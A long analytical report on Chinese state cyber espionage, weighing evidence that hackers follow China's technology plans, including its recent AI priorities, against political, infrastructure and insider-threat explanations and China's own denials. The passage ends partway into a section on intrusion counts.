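# Chinese cyber espionage and the turn toward strategic technology and AI

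## China's technology plans and its hacking services

Cyber espionage means secretly entering computer systems to copy information. Many states spy on other governments this way, but the United States and its allies accuse China of also using its military and intelligence services to steal from private companies for the benefit of Chinese competitors. Until about 2015, hackers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, took commercial secrets from almost every industry. Western governments and security firms say that Chinese spying has since concentrated on technologies that China's leaders have marked as strategic, such as semiconductors, aerospace, biotechnology and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese officials have denied the accusations throughout.

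Testing that claim requires comparing what China's planners have asked for with what its hackers have taken. The plans are public documents, but outsiders know about the hacking mainly from what prosecutors, government agencies and security companies disclose.

### From the 863 Program to Made in China 2025

China has had five-year economic plans since 1953. From the 1980s its leaders added programs for particular technologies, starting with the 863 Program, named for its date, March 1986. Four senior scientists had written to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, to warn that the country would fall behind as the United States and Europe spent heavily on high technology. Deng agreed, and the government began funding research in biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. AI was a small part of the program, which included work on intelligent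 computers and robots.

In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a medium- and long-term plan for science and technology. It called for China to spend 2.5 percent of GDP on research by 2020 and to cut its reliance on foreign technology to below 30 percent. The planners chose sixteen "megaprojects", including high-end chips, chip-making equipment, large aircraft and new drugs, but none for AI. The plan's slogan was "indigenous innovation", which its drafters defined to include improving foreign technology that Chinese firms had imported and absorbed. Foreign companies saw this as an invitation to copy their technology, though a firm can also absorb technology lawfully, through a license or joint venture.

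Made in China 2025 followed in May 2015. In the opening pages, as translated in CSET's *Notice of the State Council on the Publication of Made in China* (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University), the State Council called Chinese manufacturing "large but not strong" and conceded that the country depended heavily on foreigners for core technologies and high-end equipment. It chose ten sectors for state support:

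1. next-generation information technology, including integrated circuits, communication equipment and software
2. high-end computer-controlled machine tools and robotics
3. aviation and space equipment, including drones
4. offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships
5. advanced rail equipment
6. energy-saving and new energy vehicles, including electric cars
7. electrical equipment, including solar and wind power
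8. agricultural machinery
9. new materials
10. biopharmaceuticals and high-performance medical devices

An advisory body then published a technical roadmap, usually called the Green Book, with more than 250 targets for these sectors. According to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff study for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, the government called the roadmap non-binding, but a vice premier publicly endorsed it and most observers treat it as semi-official. One economy-wide requirement was 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and key materials. China later met its goals in about half of the sectors.

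Made in China 2025 does not include AI among its ten priority sectors. It mentions neural networks, the kind of software on which today's AI runs, alongside quantum computing in a passage on communication equipment. So when analysts say that Chinese hackers follow the plan, the claim applies to chips, aircraft and drugs but hardly to AI, for which the relevant documents came later.

### AI moves to the front

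The first of these plans, a three-year plan for AI, appeared in 2016 as part of a wider campaign to spread the use of the internet through the economy. CSET has published it in English as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. In July 2017, the State Council issued the much more ambitious New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in which it called AI a new focus of international competition. The goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

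The same document, published in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), lists China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and far too few leading researchers. DigiChina is a project, now at Stanford University, that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy. These weaknesses could be read as motives for theft, but they are also ordinary funding priorities, and the plan's remedies are laboratories, training and open-source software. The drafters also wanted military and civilian researchers to share their results with each other, which makes it hard to say whether a stolen AI technique serves a company or an army.

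The 14th Five-Year Plan, China's main planning document for 2021 to 2025, made AI a leading priority. CSET's translation lists AI first among seven frontier fields, ahead of quantum information, integrated circuits, brain science, genetics and biotechnology, clinical medicine, and the exploration of space, the deep earth, the deep sea and the poles. The planners wanted specialized AI chips and Chinese deep-learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. They also made self-reliance in science a "strategic support" for national development. The South China Morning Post's *China’s hi-tech direction for the next five years* described this as a turn away from "integrating and assimilating" foreign innovations, toward investment in home-grown ones. If that turn was real, it should reduce the demand for stolen technology in the long run, though it may increase it in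 the short run. A country has to learn how to make a foreign component before it can stop buying it.

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the previous one. Word counts are a crude measure, but the plan's contents also show the emphasis on AI. EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, translated the full text as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. It includes an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. AI again heads the list of frontier fields, where the plan calls for high-performance AI chips, the basic software to run them and new work on model design. Elsewhere, it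 calls for cheaper ways to train and run models, studies of very large computing clusters, and work to explore "pathways towards general AI".

The planners treat chips as more urgent. They put integrated circuits first in a group of core technologies that also includes machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. China is to take "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in these fields. The background is American export controls. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, noted that officials drafted the previous plan before Washington's sweeping restrictions on chip sales and before generative AI became the main field of technological rivalry. Not everyone reads the new plan as anxious. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026)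 quoted the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still felt they were catching up.

| Plan | Years | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 863 Program | from 1986 | Research on intelligent computers and robots |
| Medium- and long-term science plan | 2006–2020 | No megaproject |
| Made in China 2025 | 2015–2025 | Not one of the ten sectors |
| New Generation AI Development Plan | 2017–2030 | The whole subject, with world leadership as the goal for 2030 |
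| 14th Five-Year Plan | 2021–2025 | First of seven frontier fields |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | 2026–2030 | First of the frontier fields, plus an initiative for the whole economy |

The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026) treats China's published technology plans as real guides to what the state and Chinese companies do, at home and abroad, and notes that the chosen technologies reflect military as well as civilian priorities. Triolo is more reserved and thinks that five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance. None of the published plans instructs anyone to hack, though such an instruction, which intelligence services call tasking, would be secret.

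The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) found that China's industrial and science policies multiplied and widened in the decade after 2015. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* concluded that they now touch almost every major sector of the economy. The 15th plan covers cruise ships, ball bearings and cancer drugs. Almost any manufacturer or laboratory that hackers break into will therefore match something in a plan, so a match taken alone is weak evidence that the plan guided them. The evidence would be stronger if hackers passed over industries that the plans neglect, or if they moved to a new field soon after the planners did.

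### What the PLA was taking

The best public record of the earlier period is the criminal case that American prosecutors announced on May 19, 2014, against five officers of Unit 61398. The unit belonged to the PLA's Third Department, the branch that intercepted communications. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* described the charges as the first against known state actors for hacking. The 31 counts included economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, and covered six victims from 2006 to 2014.

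| Victim | Field | What the intruders took, according to prosecutors | Dealings with China at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Nuclear power | Designs for pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing in its AP1000 plant; executives' emails (2010–2011) | Building four plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company |
| SolarWorld | Solar panels | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs and production lines; letters to and from its lawyers (2012) | Trade case over Chinese panels sold below fair value |
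| U.S. Steel | Steel | Names and descriptions of company computers (2010) | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers |
| Allegheny Technologies | Specialty metals | Network credentials of almost every employee (2012) | Joint venture and trade dispute with a state-owned company |
| United Steelworkers | Labor union | Senior staff emails about strategy (2012) | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices |
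| Alcoa | Aluminum | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about a pending deal (2008) | Partnership with a state-owned company |

Only the Westinghouse designs, and perhaps SolarWorld's production data, are technology in the usual sense. Most of the other stolen information would have helped a Chinese company negotiate with an American one or fight it in a trade case, and the thefts tended to happen close to a deal or a ruling. Prosecutors also alleged that Unit 61398 assigned one of the officers to do programming for a state-owned company, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. If the allegations are right, a military unit was working for individual firms with specific disputes, and its thefts can be explained without a national technology plan.

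The six victims do not fairly represent what the PLA stole. A grand jury in western Pennsylvania brought the charges, and five of the six had headquarters or major offices around Pittsburgh, which partly explains why so many were in the metals industry. The wider campaign was much larger. According to a record of the case in the University of Southern California's US-China exchange database, Chinese military hackers had penetrated hundreds of American organizations since 2002. The contrast with later years is also not entirely clear-cut, because nuclear reactors were already a strategic technology in 2010 and solar power soon had a place in Made in China 2025.

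The Chinese government reacted angrily to the charges, summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues the same day (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). None of the five officers has stood trial.

### The 2015 pledge and the move to the Ministry of State Security

Sixteen months later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of intellectual property, including trade secrets and confidential business information, to give companies a competitive advantage. Because the pledge covered only theft for commercial gain, it left both sides free to spy on governments and armies, and arguably to steal a company's technology for military use. Copying a jet engine design for an airliner program would break the promise,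 but copying it for the air force might not, and investigators who detect the copying can rarely see how the design is used.

Chinese intrusions did fall around this time. Vanderlee (2022), in *China’s Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, testimony to Congress's China commission on behalf of the security firm Mandiant, put the drop in the activity that Mandiant observed at half or more between 2013 and 2016. The pledge cannot be the whole cause of a decline measured from 2013. Public exposure probably played a part, since the group that Mandiant calls APT1, which is Unit 61398, appeared to cease operations after the events of 2014. Xi was also rebuilding the armed forces. At the end of 2015 he gathered the PLA's hacking units into a new Strategic Support Force, and in early 2016 he replaced the old military regions with five theater commands, each responsible for one direction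 of possible conflict. (He dissolved the Strategic Support Force in 2024 and gave its cyber units to a new Cyberspace Force.)

This led to a division of labor. In a study of activity from 2017 to 2020, Mandiant found that groups it links to the theater commands kept mostly to their own regions. Groups it links to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, operated much more widely and were more likely to target the United States, Europe and Latin America. Hacking foreign companies and laboratories thus became largely the job of the MSS, which works through provincial and city branches and often through contractors, private companies that hack for a state agency or sell it stolen data. In one case Vanderlee described, American prosecutors alleged that the Hainan branch had set up a front company, Hainan Xiandun, whose staff made up the group APT40.

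Prosecutors in the APT40 case also alleged that the group stole intellectual property with commercial uses in October 2015, one month after the two presidents' pledge. An indictment from July 2020 alleged that two men had hacked for their own profit, with help from MSS officers in Guangdong, and had shown interest in COVID-19 vaccines and technology from many industries. Vanderlee conceded that it is less clear whether this broke the pledge, because the two were freelancers. A state that works through contractors benefits from this ambiguity even if it did not intend to create it.

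Public exposure also disrupts Chinese hacking groups somewhat less than it once did. APT10, which Mandiant associates with the MSS, went quiet for about two years after a 2018 indictment and then returned. APT41 resumed operations within a year of the September 2020 charges against its members.

### How outsiders know

Nearly all public information about these operations comes from indictments, government advisories and security firms' reports, which are useful for different purposes.

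Indictments are the most specific source. They give names, dates, victims and sometimes a description of the stolen files, because American prosecutors can demand records from email and hosting companies and draw on intelligence they never publish. But a grand jury has to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and it hears only the prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice ended its 2014 announcement by reminding readers that an indictment is "merely an accusation". Most of the accused stay in China, so defense lawyers can seldom test the evidence. Indictments also often come years after the events, and prosecutors choose cases they can describe without revealing secrets.

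Advisories are public warnings, often signed by agencies of several countries, that describe a group's methods and how to block them. They show what those governments are willing to assert together, which carries some weight because each agency stakes its reputation on the text. They seldom identify victims or give the grounds for blaming China. An advisory that lists semiconductors among the targeted sectors shows that officials believe the sector is a target, but not how many chip companies they have in mind.

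Security firms publish sooner and in more technical detail because their staff clean up after intrusions. Their view is limited to their own customers and products, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. Outsiders can still check many of their technical findings by searching their own networks for the same malicious software or server addresses. They can do the same with the many advisories that list these details.

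Attribution, the judgment that a particular group or state was responsible, usually starts with such traces. Investigators collect the malware, the addresses of the servers that controlled it, the registration details of web domains and the hours when the intruders worked. When several intrusions share enough of these features, analysts treat them as one cluster. Mandiant first gives a cluster a provisional "UNC" (uncategorized) number and keeps the "APT" label for clusters it believes are state-sponsored and mainly engaged in espionage. Other firms see different intrusions and use their own names, so one group may have several names, which do not always cover exactly the same activity.

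Linking a cluster of intrusions to a state is harder than identifying the cluster, and linking it to an office or a person is harder still. In 2018 Mandiant traced APT40 to Hainan through technical analysis of an operation against Cambodia's elections, and American charges in 2021 also placed the group there. Public attribution is about as strong as it gets when a company's forensic work and a government's investigation agree. A shared tool is poor evidence that the same people carried out two intrusions, because separate groups may have the same supplier. In early 2021 at least five Chinese clusters used the same flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software before a public fix existed, which led Vanderlee to suspect a common supplier or coordinator.

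Analysts also use the choice of victim as a clue to who carried out an intrusion, which can make arguments about China's pursuit of strategic technology circular. Mandiant separates MSS groups from PLA groups partly by how well their targets fit each organization's mission. If analysts are more inclined to blame China when the victim makes something Chinese planners want, the intrusions attributed to China will match the plans, and the match will prove little. Attributions based on servers, software and operators' mistakes avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight when the dispute is about motive.

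Even when investigators have good evidence of who was behind an intrusion, they may not know what the intruders were after. In the Exchange campaign, some of the clusters picked their victims carefully, while others scanned the internet and broke into tens of thousands of servers in practically every industry. APT10 broke into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses to reach those companies' customers. Investigators often find that hackers gathered files for removal but cannot tell which files, or whether the files left the network, particularly when the hackers have deleted the logs.

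In 2019 Mandiant found an APT41 program on the servers that handled text messages for a telecommunications company. Its configuration files held phone numbers and keywords, and it saved a message only when both matched. The keywords included the names of political leaders, military and intelligence organizations, and movements opposed to the Chinese government. They are unusually direct evidence of what a Chinese group was looking for, which in this case was political intelligence. None of the keywords Mandiant described concerned technology.

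## Four views of what Chinese hackers are after

The APT41 keywords concerned politics, but American officials more often describe Chinese hacking as an effort to obtain technology. Many of them, along with some security firms, believe hackers seek the technologies named as priorities in China's plans. Others think political intelligence and access to infrastructure now matter more. Darren Tromblay, a former American intelligence analyst, argues that insiders do more damage than hackers. The Chinese government denies the charges and accuses the United States of hacking Chinese industry. The Western accounts overlap, and the same agency may argue for more than one.

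### The plans as a shopping list

In June 2018 the White House's trade and manufacturing office published a report on how China acquires American technology. The office described Made in China 2025 as an attempt to capture the industries that will drive future growth, and listed physical theft, cyber theft and forced technology transfer among the means. It counted AI among the targeted industries, although AI is not one of the plan's ten sectors.

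The best-known version of the argument came six months later from John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division. Demers (2018), in *Statement of John C Demers*, told the Senate that the plan was "as much roadmap to theft as it is guidance to innovate". He summed up China's strategy as "rob, replicate and replace", in which China steals an American company's intellectual property, copies the technology, then pushes the company out of the Chinese market and eventually the world market. His main example was computer memory, which the Chinese government made a national priority in 2016, setting up a company to mass-produce it. Prosecutors allege that the know-how came from the American chipmaker Micron, but they accuse employees, not hackers, of taking it.

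Demers also said that from 2011 to 2018, China was involved in more than 90 percent of the department's cases of alleged economic espionage for a state's benefit, and that more than two-thirds of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. These figures show China's large share of the thefts that American prosecutors pursue, but they are little help in judging the plan's influence, since the period begins four years before the plan appeared.

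Demers conceded that in some trade-secret cases prosecutors had no admissible proof that the Chinese government had directed the theft. One case involved Sinovel, a Chinese company convicted of stealing wind-turbine technology, and another involved a scientist who took genetically modified rice seeds. He still held the government responsible because it gives intellectual property little protection, seldom helps foreign investigators, owns many companies and keeps tight political control. Those are reasonable grounds for blaming a government that tolerates theft and gains from it, but they do not establish that anyone used a plan to choose the target.

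His examples of what China wants also include steel and corn seeds, which are not among the plan's ten sectors. By his count, China had issued more than 100 five-year, scientific and sectoral plans in a decade, which makes a match even easier to find.

A looser version of the argument avoids some of these difficulties. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described collection as decentralized but guided by the goals of Made in China 2025, which he said Xi had extended to 2030 (Shedd, 2026). His *Statement for the Record*, written for a House committee on China, also listed the profit motive among the forces behind the thefts. If that is right, a company or hacker needs no orders, because the published plans show what the state will reward. This would explain why the plans contain no instructions to hack. It also makes the claim harder to refute, since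 a theft with no trace of official direction would also fit it. Shedd also said that every commercial, scientific and academic field in the United States is a target, which is hard to reconcile with a list of priorities.

Security firms have extended the argument to AI. CrowdStrike (2026), an American firm, attributes more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to China. It believes the hackers want AI capabilities that China cannot build fast enough on its own. Adam Meyers, who leads its work on hacking groups, said that China "runs cyberespionage as industrial policy". The motive is plausible, given what Chinese planners say about their country's weaknesses. But technology companies also hold other people's data and have access to their customers' networks, so the choice of victim does not prove what an intruder wanted.

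### Political intelligence and footholds in infrastructure

In October 2023 Brandon Wales, then executive director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, said he was now more worried about Chinese hackers breaking into infrastructure to disrupt it in a conflict. Ten years earlier, he said, he would have described China as mainly engaged in economic and political espionage, to help its economy and steal such things as fighter jet plans. Sebenius (2023), in *China's Hackers Are Expanding Their Strategic Objectives*, reported these remarks and added that the older kinds of espionage continued. People who share Wales's view seldom claim that technology theft has stopped, but they think it has become a smaller part of a larger effort.

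Their main evidence is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory the agency issued in February 2024 with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several partners. It describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, broke into communications, energy, transport and water organizations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, where the American military has important bases. The intruders usually came in through flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment. They then took administrators' passwords and explored the network with tools already on the machines, which left few traces for security software to find.

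After that they did very little. They came back occasionally to check that their passwords still worked, and in one case they probably copied the file of user names and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. They had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed intrusion they had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. Apart from passwords and information about the networks, they showed almost no interest in data. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment, and wrote that its behavior was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage".

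This is good evidence, because the agencies had worked inside the victims' networks and based their conclusion on what the intruders did there. A small water utility also has little that a Chinese manufacturer would want to copy. (Microsoft's earlier list of the group's targets included manufacturers and the education sector, where a technology thief might find more.) But preparing for sabotage is a different activity from espionage and may use different staff, and China could expand it without reassigning anyone who steals designs.

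The timing of the change is also unclear. Wales said that American investigators had found China-linked intrusions into infrastructure from as early as 2012, but had understood the strategy behind them only more recently. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said when the advisory came out that his agency had been dealing with the problem for a long time. Part of the apparent shift may therefore be a change in what American analysts understood.

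Volt Typhoon has remained active. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reported that the group had used a constantly changing set of hijacked devices to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, described a three-year operation that also reached government and defense networks, and cited sources who said it had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The Energy Department oversees national laboratories as well as parts of the power system, so hackers could target its facilities either to steal technology or to commit sabotage.

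Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, did steal information, but of a kind with little industrial use. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by several governments' agencies, describes intrusions into telecommunications, government, transport, lodging and military networks. The hackers focused on the large routers that carry telephone companies' traffic. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the stolen data can help Chinese intelligence services identify people and track their communications and movements around the world, which probably explains the interest in hotels and transport. The activity described in the advisory only partly overlaps with what security firms call Salt Typhoon. The NSA linked it to three Chinese companies that supply the MSS and the PLA.

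The case also shows that a match with the plans can be misleading. Communication equipment is part of Made in China 2025, so an analyst who simply counts intrusions by sector could take a hacked telephone company as a sign of technology theft. In this campaign the hackers wanted the traffic that passed through the routers, not the routers' designs.

Much other Chinese hacking is plainly political and can be explained without an industrial plan. Sebenius mentions the theft of 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials in 2023, a breach of the commerce secretary's email as she prepared to visit China, and intrusions into about two dozen government organizations in Cambodia.

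Recent official statements have emphasized technology theft less than Demers did. Testifying as director of national intelligence in March, Gabbard (2026) told senators that foreign hackers sought intelligence, options for future disruption and financial gain. She said that China aimed to displace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030, but did not mention stolen trade secrets. The omission may mean little, because her list covered Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs as well as China, and "intelligence" can include technical secrets. She was also speaking for an administration that wanted to emphasize its progress with Xi.

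The size of China's hacking program makes it harder to judge whether other aims have displaced technology theft. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said it was bigger than those of all other major nations combined. If so, technology theft could shrink as a share of Chinese hacking while the number of thefts rose.

### Insiders, recruiters and investors

Tromblay agrees with Demers about China's aims but puts more weight on insiders, people who already have access to the secrets. He makes this argument most fully in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, written in November 2025 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In his summary, he calls insiders "the most damaging vector", ahead of hacking. He includes employees who leave with files, employees who stay and keep passing information, and those who help other thieves get in.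 He also describes how Chinese companies use consulting firms and American subsidiaries to hire people who know a competitor's secrets.

His cases show why a buyer of technology might prefer such people. In the early 1990s the Chinese government tried to buy DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and food, but DuPont wanted $75 million for a license. Senior Chinese officials honored Walter Liew, a businessman, at a banquet in 1991, and he later received a list of "key tasks" that included this process. He hired former DuPont engineers and sold what they knew to subsidiaries of a state-owned company, under contracts worth $6.2 million and $17.8 million. An American court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2014. Liew's list is close to a literal shopping list, but it went to a consultant rather than a hacker and long predated Made in China 2025.

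In a later case, a Chinese company set up a subsidiary in Houston in 2014 to acquire the know-how to make syntactic foam, a material for deep-sea equipment. The subsidiary hired people who had worked for a Swedish manufacturer with an office in the same city, and they brought several trade secrets with them. The subsidiary's president, Shan Shi, had promised to "digest" and "absorb" American technology and build a production line in China. A court convicted him in 2019 of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

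Employees can also defeat security measures that would stop an intruder. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, photographed documents on her screen to get around the company's controls. The files described coatings for food packaging that several companies had spent about $120 million to develop. She planned to produce the coatings with a Chinese partner and sought an award from the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruited scientists working abroad. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021. Tromblay also points out that insiders who stay in their jobs can keep updating a Chinese company, whereas stolen files gradually become outdated.

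Many of these cases ended in guilty pleas or convictions, so their evidence is firmer than that in most hacking indictments. But they are a poor guide to how much of the theft insiders carry out, because police can reach an employee in Houston or Atlanta but usually not a hacker in Shanghai. A count of convictions would therefore exaggerate the role of insiders and could hide much larger thefts by hackers. Tromblay supports his ranking with examples rather than a comparison of losses.

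Tromblay's examples also don't show that insiders have replaced hackers. One of the earliest is Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer who volunteered his services to China in 1979. Tromblay mentions the drop in detected Chinese intrusions between 2013 and 2016, but he also quotes Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warns that the hackers may simply have become stealthier. Tromblay thinks state hacking continued after the 2015 pledge. Some operations used both insiders and hacking. In one, Chinese intelligence officers gave an employee of a French aerospace firm malware to install from a USB drive.

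Tromblay supports Demers on the choice of targets. He rejects an old idea among some FBI analysts that Chinese spies gather whatever scraps of information they come across, and argues that several people going after the same technology is a sign of coordination. His examples include three thefts from Apple's self-driving car project and the syntactic foam case, and he matches both technologies to Made in China 2025.

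Tromblay is less convincing when he moves from theft to ordinary business. The Chinese technology company Baidu opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2011 and later a research center. Tromblay writes that it is a "short step" from joining such a firm to giving it a former employer's secrets, but he describes no theft by the center's staff. Companies everywhere also learn from one another by hiring experienced people. Investment and network connections raise the same problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported that congressional investigators had found three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies still holding equipment, data-center space or network links in the United States. DiMolfetta also reported that one of the companies' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Internet traffic crosses many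 companies' networks, so the route alone does not show that the company helped the hackers.

### The Chinese government's answer

Chinese officials say that their government opposes hacking and that its accusers have offered no proof. On August 27, 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded to a question about the US Justice Department's seizure of web domains belonging to two hacking platforms. The department said Chinese state hackers had used the platforms against critical infrastructure. Lin said the American statement lacked factual evidence and called the United States "the world's biggest hacking and surveillance empire", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

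Officials also say that the accusations are meant to hold China back. In November 2026 Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that China was "highly likely" to use AI routinely for hacking by 2028. Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026) reports her saying that the accusation was speculative and a pretext for curbing Chinese AI. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) has her accusing Britain of pouring the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks. She had a point about speculation, since the British agency was making a prediction, but the prediction was about how hackers will use AI, not whether they steal it.

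Mao instead credits China's progress to scientific self-reliance and open cooperation. She said so in September 2026, after American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models, though she said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). China does have capable AI researchers and spends heavily on the field, so theft need not be the main reason for its success, but it could still be stealing as well.

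The counter-accusations are more specific than the denials. *US cyberattacks target China's military industrial sectors* (Cao, 2025), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, describes two cases that the Cyber Security Association of China made public. In the first, the association said, American intelligence agencies used a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into a major defense company. They controlled one of its central servers from July 2022 to July 2023, used it to take over more than 50 important devices, and stole emails about product designs and system parameters from 11 people, including senior managers. In the second, it said, they used flaws in a communications and satellite internet company's electronic file systems to break into the company from July to November 2024.

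The association also counted more than 600 attacks on important Chinese institutions by foreign state-sponsored groups in 2024, though it did not attribute all of them to the United States. Lin has since cited an NSA operation against China's National Time Service Center, which maintains the country's standard time. He said the Americans were preparing for large-scale sabotage there, an accusation similar to the one American agencies make about Volt Typhoon.

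The association's account includes dates, methods and the kinds of data taken, but its evidence for American involvement is thin. It traced the attacks to internet addresses in countries including Germany, Finland, South Korea, Singapore, Romania and the Netherlands, and said the attackers had used addresses abroad to hide who they were. This is common practice, and hackers from any country could have done it. Cao's article does not name the victims or give a technical reason for blaming American agencies rather than another country's. The charge is still plausible, because both companies did military work and the 2015 agreement did not forbid either country from spying on the other's armed forces. For the same reason, even if every detail is true, the cases do not show that the United States steals designs to help American companies compete.

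Courts have tested few of the hacking charges, but the claim that there is no evidence is overstated, because CISA published technical traces of Volt Typhoon. Even extensive American hacking of Chinese companies would not rule out Chinese hacking of American ones.

### Where the views part

The four accounts lead to different expectations on four questions. Some predictions in the table are inferred from an account rather than made by its supporters.

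| Question | If hackers follow the plans | If politics and infrastructure come first | If insiders matter most | If the Chinese government is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do targets match the plans more closely than chance? | Yes, and hackers move to new fields soon after the planners do | Only weakly; governments, telecoms and utilities stand out, and activity follows political tensions | Yes, but the match is clearest in recruitment and insider cases | No; any match comes from how the accusers select cases |
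| Who chooses the targets? | State agencies, or contractors who know what the state will reward | Intelligence services and the military, for their own purposes | Companies, universities and recruiters, as well as intelligence officers | No state body; any hacking is a crime |
| Are hackers breaking into AI developers? | Yes, for model weights, code and training methods | Sometimes, but mainly for information about users or access to other networks | Less often than employees leave with files | Not on the state's behalf |
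| Does querying a model count as espionage? | Yes, if it fills a gap in Chinese technology | No, since it yields little political or military intelligence | Yes, as a case of ordinary-looking access | No; the accusation is a smear |

Because the plans cover so much of the economy, a fair test of the first question would compare Chinese groups with criminals or with hackers from other countries, who have no reason to follow China's plans. If all of them favor the same industries, the plans explain little about why Chinese groups choose their targets.

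Evidence about who chooses the targets has to come mostly from inside the operations, such as messages between hackers and officials or contracts with a state agency. The order of events also matters, because a contractor who breaks into a company after receiving a request is pursuing a target someone else chose, while one who steals first and then looks for a buyer may only be guessing what the state wants.

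What intruders gain from hacking an AI developer depends largely on what they take. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without its developer. Stolen customer conversations may tell an intruder a good deal about those customers but nothing about how to build AI.

The dispute over queries is partly about what counts as espionage. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger AI model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, and China's foreign ministry rejected the charge, as Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). A customer who queries a model is using a service its owner provides, not breaking in, but may still be violating the terms of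 service or hiding who is behind the account. If analysts count such queries as espionage, they will find much more Chinese spying on AI companies, even if hackers have not broken into any more of them.

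## What the counts of intrusions can show

If China's plans guide its hackers, the industries in those plans should appear among the victims more often than by chance. Several organizations count Chinese intrusions, but they count different things, and most try to measure how much hacking there is rather than what drives it.

### The fall that began in 2014

The security firm FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, published an early count in *Redline Drawn* (2016). It reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 "network compromises", cases in which a group got into a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 affected American organizations and 80 affected organizations elsewhere, including one Chinese conglomerate.

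The monthly number of intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 pledge, and dropped further in the run-up to Xi's visit to Washington. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years. Mandiant later gave a much lower figure, half or more between 2013 and 2016. Both may be right, because the percentage depends heavily on the starting month.

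FireEye concluded that the hackers had become more focused, as did Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. He said the hackers used to copy everything and sort it later, so a group that wanted solar panel designs also took price lists. This may have made their aims look more commercial than they were. If he is right, part of the shift from commercial secrets to strategic technology is only a change in how carefully hackers choose files. Some of the fall in the number of intrusions counted may also reflect greater stealth.

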